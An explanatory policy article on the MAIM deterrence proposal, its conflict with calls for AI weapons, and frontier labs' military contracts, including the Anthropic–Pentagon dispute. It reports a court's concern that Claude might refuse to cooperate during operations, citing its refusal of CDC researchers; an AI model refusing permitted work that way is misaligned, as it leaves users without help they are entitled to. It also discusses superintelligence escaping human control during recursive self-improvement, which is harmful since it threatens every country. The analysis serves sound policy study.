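# Fielding AI weapons and drones while deterring rival superintelligence projects

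## What is mutual AI deterrence, and why does it come with a call for AI weapons?

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers in which a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, models MAIM on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and the name echoes MAD, mutual assured destruction.

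In the same paper, the three authors urge states to arm themselves with AI. They want more drone factories, AI in military command, and AI systems that can break into an enemy's computers. The deterrence and weapons proposals are in different chapters, and it is not obvious that a government can follow both.

### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat either way

The argument starts from how quickly one country might pull ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors rather than merely assist human scientists. Two early critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that either leading country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that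 a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that no rival could close, because only the leader would be doing research at machine speed. They added that most frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models, are planning for a recursion, and that a defense ministry cannot base its country's safety on the hope that the laboratories are wrong.

Suppose one state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. It would have large numbers of AI scientists and engineers better than any human, and could set them to work on weapons. These might include missile defenses good enough to blunt a nuclear strike, devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, new generations of drones, and cyberattacks that take down a whole country's infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja think the particular weapon matters less than how fast the leading state could invent and field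 the next one. Most military inequalities are, in their words, "costly but bearable", but this one would not be. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the end point a strategic monopoly, power so great that it overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy.

The state could also lose control of its superintelligence. Human oversight would be limited during a recursion, when the systems would be changing fastest. A superintelligence that nobody controls endangers every country, including the one that built it and that country's allies.

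A rival does not need to know which of these outcomes is coming, because it loses in both. This is important to the argument because states usually calm an arms race by reassuring each other about their intentions, and reassurance addresses only the first case. A government can promise to use its superintelligence kindly and still be unable to promise that it will keep control of it. Even in the first case, promises are weak. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine what Washington could say beforehand that would bind it once it had superintelligence, when the normal mechanisms of international pressure would no longer apply.

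The step to a strategic monopoly is less certain than the rest. Delaney notes that even an early superintelligence might fail to cancel a large nuclear arsenal. States can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every launcher by exotic means would probably miss a few, which could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. The leader would then have only subnuclear dominance, meaning military superiority that subdues rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrent. Those rivals would still have a great deal to fear, but they would have less reason to gamble on a preventive attack because they would keep their nuclear missiles. How much less is hard to say, and the answer matters for AI weapons, which mostly offer subnuclear dominance rather than a strategic monopoly.

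### Why states would sabotage rather than wait, and how far they might go

If the danger is real, a state that is behind and waits until its rival has finished a recursion may be unable to change the outcome. Sabotage before then looks feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that an owner cannot easily move them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and the supply chain for the best chips as fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer considerably. They conclude that states both want to disrupt a rival's superintelligence project and are able to.

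*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible measures as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile acts from mild to severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with a model, its training data or the chip plants, so that the project goes wrong without an obvious culprit.
3. Overt cyberattack, for instance on a data center's cooling or on the power plants that feed it.
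4. Physical strikes on data centers. The authors consider these probably unnecessary. Iranian strikes on commercial data centers in March 2026 have since given the rung a precedent of a kind.
5. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

An escalation ladder is useful to both parties. The target gets several chances to back down before the attacker uses explosives. The attacker can find out whether quieter methods work, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes it may not know until it has tried them. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favors stopping frontier AI development well before superintelligence.) Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early, limited act of sabotage tells the other side it has crossed a line, if earlier talk has failed to get that across. Delaney's ladder is longer. It includes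 assassinating AI researchers and, beyond conventional missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear detonations in the upper atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply with each step.

The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter states from starting the race, or make them run it slowly and in the open. Delaney points out that the proposal combines a forecast that great powers will behave this way with a recommendation that they should, because a shared slow advance under mutual threat is safer than the alternatives. He breaks the forecast into three steps, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China behind. First, China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence (about 70%). Second, China takes action that delays American AI development by six months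 or more (60%, given the first step). Third, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%, given the first two). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's hunches, and he concedes that the steps interact, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The breakdown still helps show where people disagree, since someone can accept every claim about the danger of superintelligence and think the forecast fails at the third step.

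Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, the American policy research institute, also objected that a state loses about as much by stopping its own program as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is worth making even against a state that refuses to stop. It pushes that state away from the riskiest methods and forces it to spend money on defenses that would otherwise have gone into research. If the state carries on regardless, everyone else learns what it intends. This is a fair answer, but it concedes part of the objection. Against a sufficiently determined rival, MAIM becomes a way of imposing delay and gathering evidence, and the word "deterrence" fits it less well.

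### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack through the certainty of retaliation afterward. Under MAIM, a rival strikes a superintelligence project before it succeeds, so Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that this removes some familiar requirements of nuclear strategy. States would not need a force that can survive a first strike, and the saboteur would not even need to be identifiable, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. The comparison to Iran is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the states MAIM mainly concerns have many.

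MAIM also differs from MAD in its trigger. A nuclear strike is a discrete event, but progress toward superintelligence is incremental, so a careful state could expand its computing capacity and training runs in steps too small to seem to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami-slicing. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades an opponent that the forbidden act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that success would not be worth the consequences. MAD works by punishment, while the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder work by denial, which strategists tend to regard as more stable when it is credible. But if sabotage can only slow a project, the deterring state has to climb toward the top rung, where it is threatening punishment.

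In Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, MAIM also doesn't need to last as long as MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for generations. MAIM has to hold for some years, until states can move to limits they verify together by inspecting data centers and tracking chips.

### Three parts, one of them military

Deterrence is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. It addresses destabilizing superweapons and loss of control while AI is developing more advanced AI. Nonproliferation would keep advanced AI chips, and openly downloadable models with expert skill in virology or hacking, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness covers what a state does to be strong in an economy and a world order that AI is reshaping. It addresses a shift in the basis of national power and the slower erosion of human control as people hand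 more decisions to machines.

Most of the competitiveness chapter is about chips, law and jobs. It describes dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips as the West's most critical weakness and calls for guaranteed supplies from elsewhere. The chapter also has a military section, which makes three recommendations. States should expand drone production and secure the supply chains so that a rival cannot cut off the parts. They should use AI in military command to sort information and speed up decisions. They should also use AI for cyber offense.

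*Superintelligence Strategy* calls on states to "expand their arsenal of cyberattacks to disable threatening AI projects". Hacking would then be both the main instrument of deterrence and a branch of military strength. An appendix suggests measuring progress on MAIM by the number of critical zero-days (software flaws unknown to the defender) that could cripple a major AI project.

The call for deterrence comes with a call for weapons because a country that gave up military AI would lose its means of sabotage and fall behind in ordinary military strength, and a weak country's threats do not deter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are trying to rule out one kind of AI program while letting the rest of great-power competition continue. They write that the measures "do not halt but stabilize progress".

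### Where the two recommendations collide

The paper lists next-generation drones and AI cyberweapons among possible "subnuclear superweapons", inventions that could give one state dominance without changing the nuclear balance. A few chapters later, it recommends building drones and AI hacking systems. If the United States followed that recommendation, a Chinese general who took the earlier warning seriously would have reason for alarm, as would an American general if China did the same.

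I think fielding drones, at least, is mostly consistent with deterring rival superintelligence projects. The drones on the list of superweapons are ones a superintelligence might design, and they are nothing like cheap one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from the rate of invention, and a drone factory does not speed up AI research.

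For drones this mostly works.

It works much less well for hacking systems. Skill at finding flaws in software comes largely from general training, and MIRI observes that a new model that leads the field in programming probably also brings new ability at developing AI. A state trying to build the best possible AI hacker, for reasons the paper endorses, would be training much the same general model that might start a recursion.

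The second conflict concerns relative strength. Superpowers, the authors write, "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Their appendix has numbers for zero-days, high-end chips whose location is unknown, the share of such chips that a country makes at home, and the share of its economy that comes from AI. It has none for how large a gap between two states would be too large, although that gap is supposed to trigger the sabotage. Delaney also argues that "the gap in capabilities is what counts", and that there is no threshold at which being a week ahead brings supremacy. Yet the appendix gives the goal of competitiveness as improving "relative power over other states", so a government that pursues this goal should expect an attack if its lead grows too large.

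Hendrycks and Khoja answer the general complaint that red lines are vague by naming one, the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation on its own. They say this would clearly warrant disruption. Beyond that, they defend vagueness. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, but have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. They also note that courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. Delaney gives a similar example. No one has published exactly what would get a Russian aircraft shot down near NATO borders, yet Russia is more careful there than it would otherwise be.

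These examples all involve an act that both sides would recognize, such as a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace. A disadvantage in AI builds up over years, partly from things that no one regards as hostile, and the leading state may not agree that it is far ahead. So it matters which trigger a rival uses. If the trigger is the recursion, an army can buy drones and planning software freely, and most of the tension goes away, apart from the problem of the AI hacker. If the trigger is the size of the gap, every successful military AI program moves a state closer to the point where its rivals act. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes both triggers, so states that adopted the strategy could sincerely disagree about which one they had accepted.

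Some analysts would resolve this difficulty by dropping the threat of sabotage. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop answers to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Their strategy in effect keeps much of the military half of the Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang program and discards the other half. It also conflicts with that program's deterrence logic, because Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. MIRI would instead keep the deterrence but move the red line much earlier,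 to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe. That would make deterrence easier to run and leave far less room for an AI arms program.

### Four conditions for deterrence to work

Whether AI weapons and MAIM can coexist depends on what MAIM needs in order to function. MIRI drew up a checklist of seven items from the general theory of deterrence. The forbidden act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it. Its capability and its will must both be credible. The cost it threatens must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to costs at all. For the narrower question of military AI, four conditions are enough. They are this reference's own summary of the paper and its critics, and none of the authors states them in this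 form:

1. Rivals can detect a dangerous project.
2. They can distinguish it from AI use that they are willing to tolerate.
3. They have believable means of stopping it.
4. They can stop it without starting a wider war.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) addresses the first condition, detection, and warns that states could either miss a breakthrough or needlessly attack a harmless project. The second condition, distinction, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* itself, which calls for states to learn to tell "destabilizing AI projects" from "acceptable use" so that nobody destroys a data center that merely runs consumer services. A state can meet the first condition without meeting the second, because a satellite may easily find a huge new data center without revealing whether the work inside is weather forecasting, target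 selection or recursive AI self-improvement.

The third condition, believable means, covers both capability and will, which are in the middle of MIRI's list. Military AI might help MAIM meet this condition, since better cyberweapons are better tools of sabotage. The fourth condition corresponds to the last step in Delaney's forecast, where the sabotaged state decides whether to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had this condition in mind when they advised building data centers in remote places, away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. An army that runs operations from the same buildings undoes some of that benefit, because a strike on the AI project is then also a strike on the army.

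The four do not include MIRI's last two items, which are how much a state stands to gain from superintelligence and whether it weighs the downsides at all. Both matter to MAIM as a whole, but AI weapons affect them only indirectly.

The third and fourth conditions also depend on each other. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if frontier projects become highly resistant to cyberattack and other quiet sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles remains, and the result is "a dangerously unstable situation". The middle rungs of the ladder let a state act forcefully without going to war. Military work gives a government strong reasons to harden its AI projects, since it needs to keep rivals out of its targeting software, and each improvement in that security removes one of the milder ways of stopping the project.

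## How did frontier AI laboratories become military suppliers?

The more an army relies on a laboratory's models, the more reason it has to protect the laboratory. The US military's reliance is recent. At the start of 2024, OpenAI still barred military use of its models. On May 1, 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced that its classified networks would run AI from eight companies, including OpenAI.

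### New rules and first partners

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until January 10, 2024. The company then dropped the military ban but kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). A spokesman said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as OpenAI did not develop weapons in the narrow sense. She thought relying on that distinction would be disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Much of what the laboratories have since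 sold to the Pentagon is part of that larger system.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept its general rules and wrote exceptions into contracts instead. *Expanding access to Claude for government* (June 2024) allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity, but kept the bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gave the company more latitude by letting it tailor the restrictions in a government contract to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided that it judges the safeguards adequate. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Anthropic's public policy what a particular agency may do with Claude.

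In November 2024, Meta announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Nick Clegg, 2024) that US defense agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, which anyone can download. Gizmodo noted in *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* that this was a shift away from Meta's own acceptable-use policy. According to Clegg, Scale AI was already fine-tuning Llama (training the finished model further on specialized material) for work such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

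The same month, Anthropic and the data-analysis contractor Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. Palantir hosted Claude in a cloud environment cleared for secret data and claimed to be the first company to bring it into classified settings.

In December 2024 OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. Anduril (2024) said the partnership aimed to protect US and allied forces from drones and other aerial devices. *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (Axios, 2024) reported that the partners planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the combined system could detect, assess and respond to attacks in real time. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had kept its ban on weapons. Whether a system that "responds" to an incoming drone is a weapon depends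 on where one draws the line that Suchman criticized.

Google followed in February 2025, when it rewrote its AI principles and dropped a 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance. It had apparently made that promise because employees revolted over its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, according to *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* (Bicheno, 2025). Google didn't mention the deletion in its announcement, *Responsible AI*, but SiliconANGLE covered it in *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In the announcement, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on technology that "supports national security". It also promised to consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on general-purpose technology that is already widely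 available, a question worth asking of every later deal.

### The contracts of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for government customers who handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the company as saying that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. That month OpenAI also announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and began offering custom national security models on a limited basis.

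On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a multistep task by itself, in areas including warfighting, intelligence and business administration (CDAO, 2025).

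A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and it can spend far less. At the start of OpenAI's contract, the office committed $1.9 million, less than 1% of the ceiling, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The agreement was for prototypes, with work due to run until July 2026. Sums like these do not make the Pentagon an important source of income for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. The 2025 awards mattered more for the experience they gave the laboratories with military work and officers with the models.

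### Onto the classified networks

In the last days of February 2026, the government ended its contracts with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for fully automated strikes or for mass surveillance of Americans. xAI had reached a deal for classified use a few days earlier, and OpenAI reached one on February 27.

OpenAI published some of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI enforces these limits through technical arrangements as well as contract terms. The models run only in the cloud, never on devices in the field. OpenAI operates and updates its own safety filters, and its engineers with security clearances work with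 the users. The National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the models.

The published clause on weapons is weaker than the rule it is meant to enforce. It forbids the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who has pressed the Pentagon about these contracts, points out that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and she asked the defense secretary to explain what that means in practice. OpenAI says the contract fixes today's laws and policies in place even if the government later changes them. But in the text it published, the only autonomous-weapons policy with a date is the directive, which is cited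 for testing requirements. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on board, which a cloud-only deal excludes. This argument is stronger but incomplete, since a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant data center.

The agreements of May 1, 2026, extended classified access to many more suppliers. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department of War named SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It called all eight leading frontier AI companies, though the term fits some of them loosely. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out computing power, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, as Warren noted. Google was included even though more than 600 of its employees had demanded that it not supply AI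 for classified operations. In 2018, a staff revolt had apparently won a promise from management.

The eight companies may deploy on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, and Level 7 holds more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). The only condition the department announced was "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details, so the announcement didn't mean that all eight had models running.

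Warren said that as of July 6, 2026, the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the full texts by July 20 and asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and whether any had received narrower language than Anthropic was offered. The Pentagon and Anthropic were still in court.

### What the models do

Decision support software, the military use closest to combat, sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans to human officers. The Pentagon's best-known example is the Maven Smart System, part of the project that upset Google's staff in 2018. In July 2025 the CDAO listed Maven among the data platforms where it had already embedded generative models.

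Most public descriptions of how Maven works come from the press. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* reports that systems of this kind combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and social media posts, and recommend targets within minutes. Officers then decide what to strike. Anthropic and Palantir described Claude's role in Palantir's software more modestly, as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns and helping to review and prepare documents, while officials kept their authority to decide. It is unclear which steps depend on the language model. An army has a much stronger reason to want the best model available if the model ranks targets than if it mostly summarizes reports, which last year's model could probably do well enough.

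Israel's army was using decision-support systems in Gaza before the frontier laboratories signed their defense deals. The Gospel proposes buildings and equipment as targets, and Lavender proposes people, based on their contacts, communications and movements. Dawn repeats reports that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men and that internal reviews found it 90% accurate, which means about 3,700 mistakes. Officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on some recommendations. These figures are second-hand, but they show how little a human's final decision can mean.

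Anthropic first allowed its models to be used for intelligence analysis, and it expected agencies to use Claude Gov for threat assessment and strategic planning as well. More users probably do office work than anything else. The Department of War counted more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. That is at most a few prompts per person per week, so the platform has reached a large part of the department but is not yet central to most people's work.

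Cyber work is harder to classify. OpenAI's 2025 contract covers cyber defense. In October 2025, Axios's *Scoop* (2025) cited an unnamed source who said government customers were using Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats, but that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. Anthropic's spokesperson did not respond, and the company lost its contracts four months later. This one person's account is the only evidence in the record that a laboratory was preparing to sell the ability that *Superintelligence Strategy* most strongly recommends states have.

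### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and the US government has confirmed that frontier models were used in the war. In March it acknowledged that the military was still using Claude in the war even though Anthropic's contracts had ended. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that Project Maven was using xAI's Grok model, and that the Maven system had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

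Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) both put Grok in the headline, but in the words quoted, Stanley credited Maven with the 2,000 targets and Grok only with "greatly increased operational efficiency". Grok's role is also uncertain because xAI's deal for classified use was only days old when the war began. If the 96 hours were the opening of the campaign, the main language model in Maven may well have been Claude. eWeek adds that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself.

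The more specific accounts are press claims. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* reported 1,000 targets on the first day and said Claude helped with real-time targeting and ranking targets. Dawn reported 900 strikes in 12 hours. Valantin (2026), in *The Iran War*, reported a combined American and Israeli total of more than 4,000 targets in four days. These numbers are compatible with Stanley's, but none shows how many targets a model proposed or how many planners had chosen before the war.

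Dawn also called such a pace "logistically impossible" with traditional human planning. That is doubtful, because Valantin wrote that the first day's strikes were almost double those on the first day of the Iraq war in 2003, so planners without language models managed more than half as many. AI probably did speed up the campaign, but by how much is unknown. Valantin and Millennium Post both cite a strike that reportedly killed about 175 people at a girls' school as a warning about errors in AI-assisted war, but neither gives evidence that a model proposed the target.

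### What is known about China

American companies cite rival armies' use of AI as a reason for their own military work, but give little detail about it. OpenAI justified its classified deal partly by "potential adversaries who are increasingly integrating AI technologies into their systems", without naming a country, a model or a use. Meta's Nick Clegg wrote that China was racing to develop its own open models, which is little evidence of how its army uses AI.

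The most concrete claim from this period is about an American model, Meta's Llama, which China had "militarized" before Meta made its offer to the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo. Meta could have done little to prevent that, because anyone who downloads a model can adapt it. The claim is not evidence of whether or how the Chinese military uses Chinese models.

It is reasonable to assume that China's army uses Chinese models for at least some of the same office and intelligence work. These American statements are not enough to establish which laboratories supply it, whether their models run on classified networks, or whether any of those models helps choose targets. The American record is long partly because of press releases, senators' letters and lawsuits, so a shorter Chinese record would not show that China's army was doing less.

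### Five degrees of integration

The table sorts the deals into five levels by how deeply the armed forces are involved in a laboratory's work. One company can be at several levels at once.

| Degree | What the military has | Known cases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial access | The use of general-purpose models, much as a civilian customer would use them | GenAI.mil; Llama as Meta publishes it | Official and company announcements |
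| 2. A copy on a classified network | A finished model on servers cleared for secret data | Claude through Palantir from 2024; xAI and OpenAI deals of February 2026; the eight companies of May 2026, some without final contracts | Strong that the deals exist, weak on their terms |
| 3. A version trained for the military | A model that a company has adapted with further training | Scale AI's Llama; OpenAI's planned work with Anduril; probably Claude Gov and OpenAI's custom models | Company statements, with little on how they did the training |
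| 4. Reserved computing power | A share of a laboratory's chips set aside for military work, beyond the servers that run a classified copy | None confirmed | Unclear; the government has argued in court that an xAI data center supports military operations |
| 5. Military direction of training | A say in what a new general model learns, or when a laboratory trains it | None confirmed | Contracts mostly unpublished |

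Some of these placements are uncertain. Anthropic called Claude Gov a custom set of models, which could mean extensive retraining on intelligence material or a modest adjustment so that Claude refuses fewer requests. The "Grok Gov Model" in Stanley's statement may be a military version or the ordinary model on a government server.

Supplying a classified copy of a model is also hard to separate from reserving computing power. The eight companies agreed to "provide resources" for deployment on the classified networks, which could include a great many chips. Running finished models for hundreds of thousands of officers would take a lot of computing power without producing a new model. Reserved chips matter more for mutual deterrence if the military can use them for training.

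The limited evidence available suggests that the military does not direct how laboratories train their models. If it did, a laboratory would resemble a state-run project, in which the government directs frontier development whether or not it owns the company. OpenAI writes that it keeps full control of its safety systems and refuses to supply models without safety training, and a customer that begins by committing $1.9 million has little leverage over a laboratory's next model. Military influence could grow through OpenAI's promise to give government customers insight into "what's coming next" and through the department's planned working group with the heads of frontier laboratories and cloud providers.

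Congress has mostly not asked whether the military has reserved chips or has a say in training AI models. Warren's ten questions to the Pentagon cover targets, surveillance, testing and the choice of companies, but neither of those subjects. The full contracts she requested might show whether the military has either arrangement.

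## Does military demand lead governments to run superintelligence projects themselves?

A government that starts out buying AI models could plausibly end up directing how laboratories train them. In that case, its army would come to depend on a few suppliers, and the government would object to the limits they put on the use of their models. If a supplier refused to lift those limits, the government would compel it by law. A government that can dictate the terms for a finished model might also decide what the next model learns, which would make the laboratory a state-run project.

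In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon moved the United States part of the way toward a government-run project. Nobody tried to direct training, however, and the government pushed the lab away instead of taking it over.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the rules for military users of Claude were already looser than the commercial ones by January 2026. They allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The order is firmer evidence on cyber operations than the unnamed source in Axios.

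In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

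The Pentagon's concern was who decides how the military uses AI. On January 9 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" provision. Michael later told the court that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two red lines. No commander would want to plan an operation that depended on such a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued more broadly that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty for missions that depend on it. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its red lines, because it could not see the department's prompts and could not alter or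 shut down a model it had delivered.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said the department had "many other vendors" to choose from. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry toward national defense, to declare Anthropic essential and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin noted that the two threats contradict each other, because a company cannot easily be both dangerous and indispensable. Hegseth chose the supply chain designation, which, unlike using the Defense Production Act, would not move Anthropic toward state control.

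### The designation in court

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies already using it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation under two laws on March 3, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

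One of the laws, section 3252 of the military code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems because an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government had by then backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and was relying mostly on its distrust of a company that had criticized it in the press. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic due process. She also noted that the law does not let a secretary forbid contractors' unrelated business. Michael's emails weakened the government's case. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

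The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin had given the same kind of evidence little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

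Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in the court record. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The court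 had not ruled on the request by November 20. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Judge Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

### How far the dispute went down the path

The Pentagon did depend on Claude, but only briefly. American forces kept using it in the war with Iran after the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and the department gave itself until September 30 to finish removing the company's products. That is quick for replacing a military supplier. By May, eight other companies had agreed to serve the Pentagon's classified networks, so it could drop one supplier and still have others.

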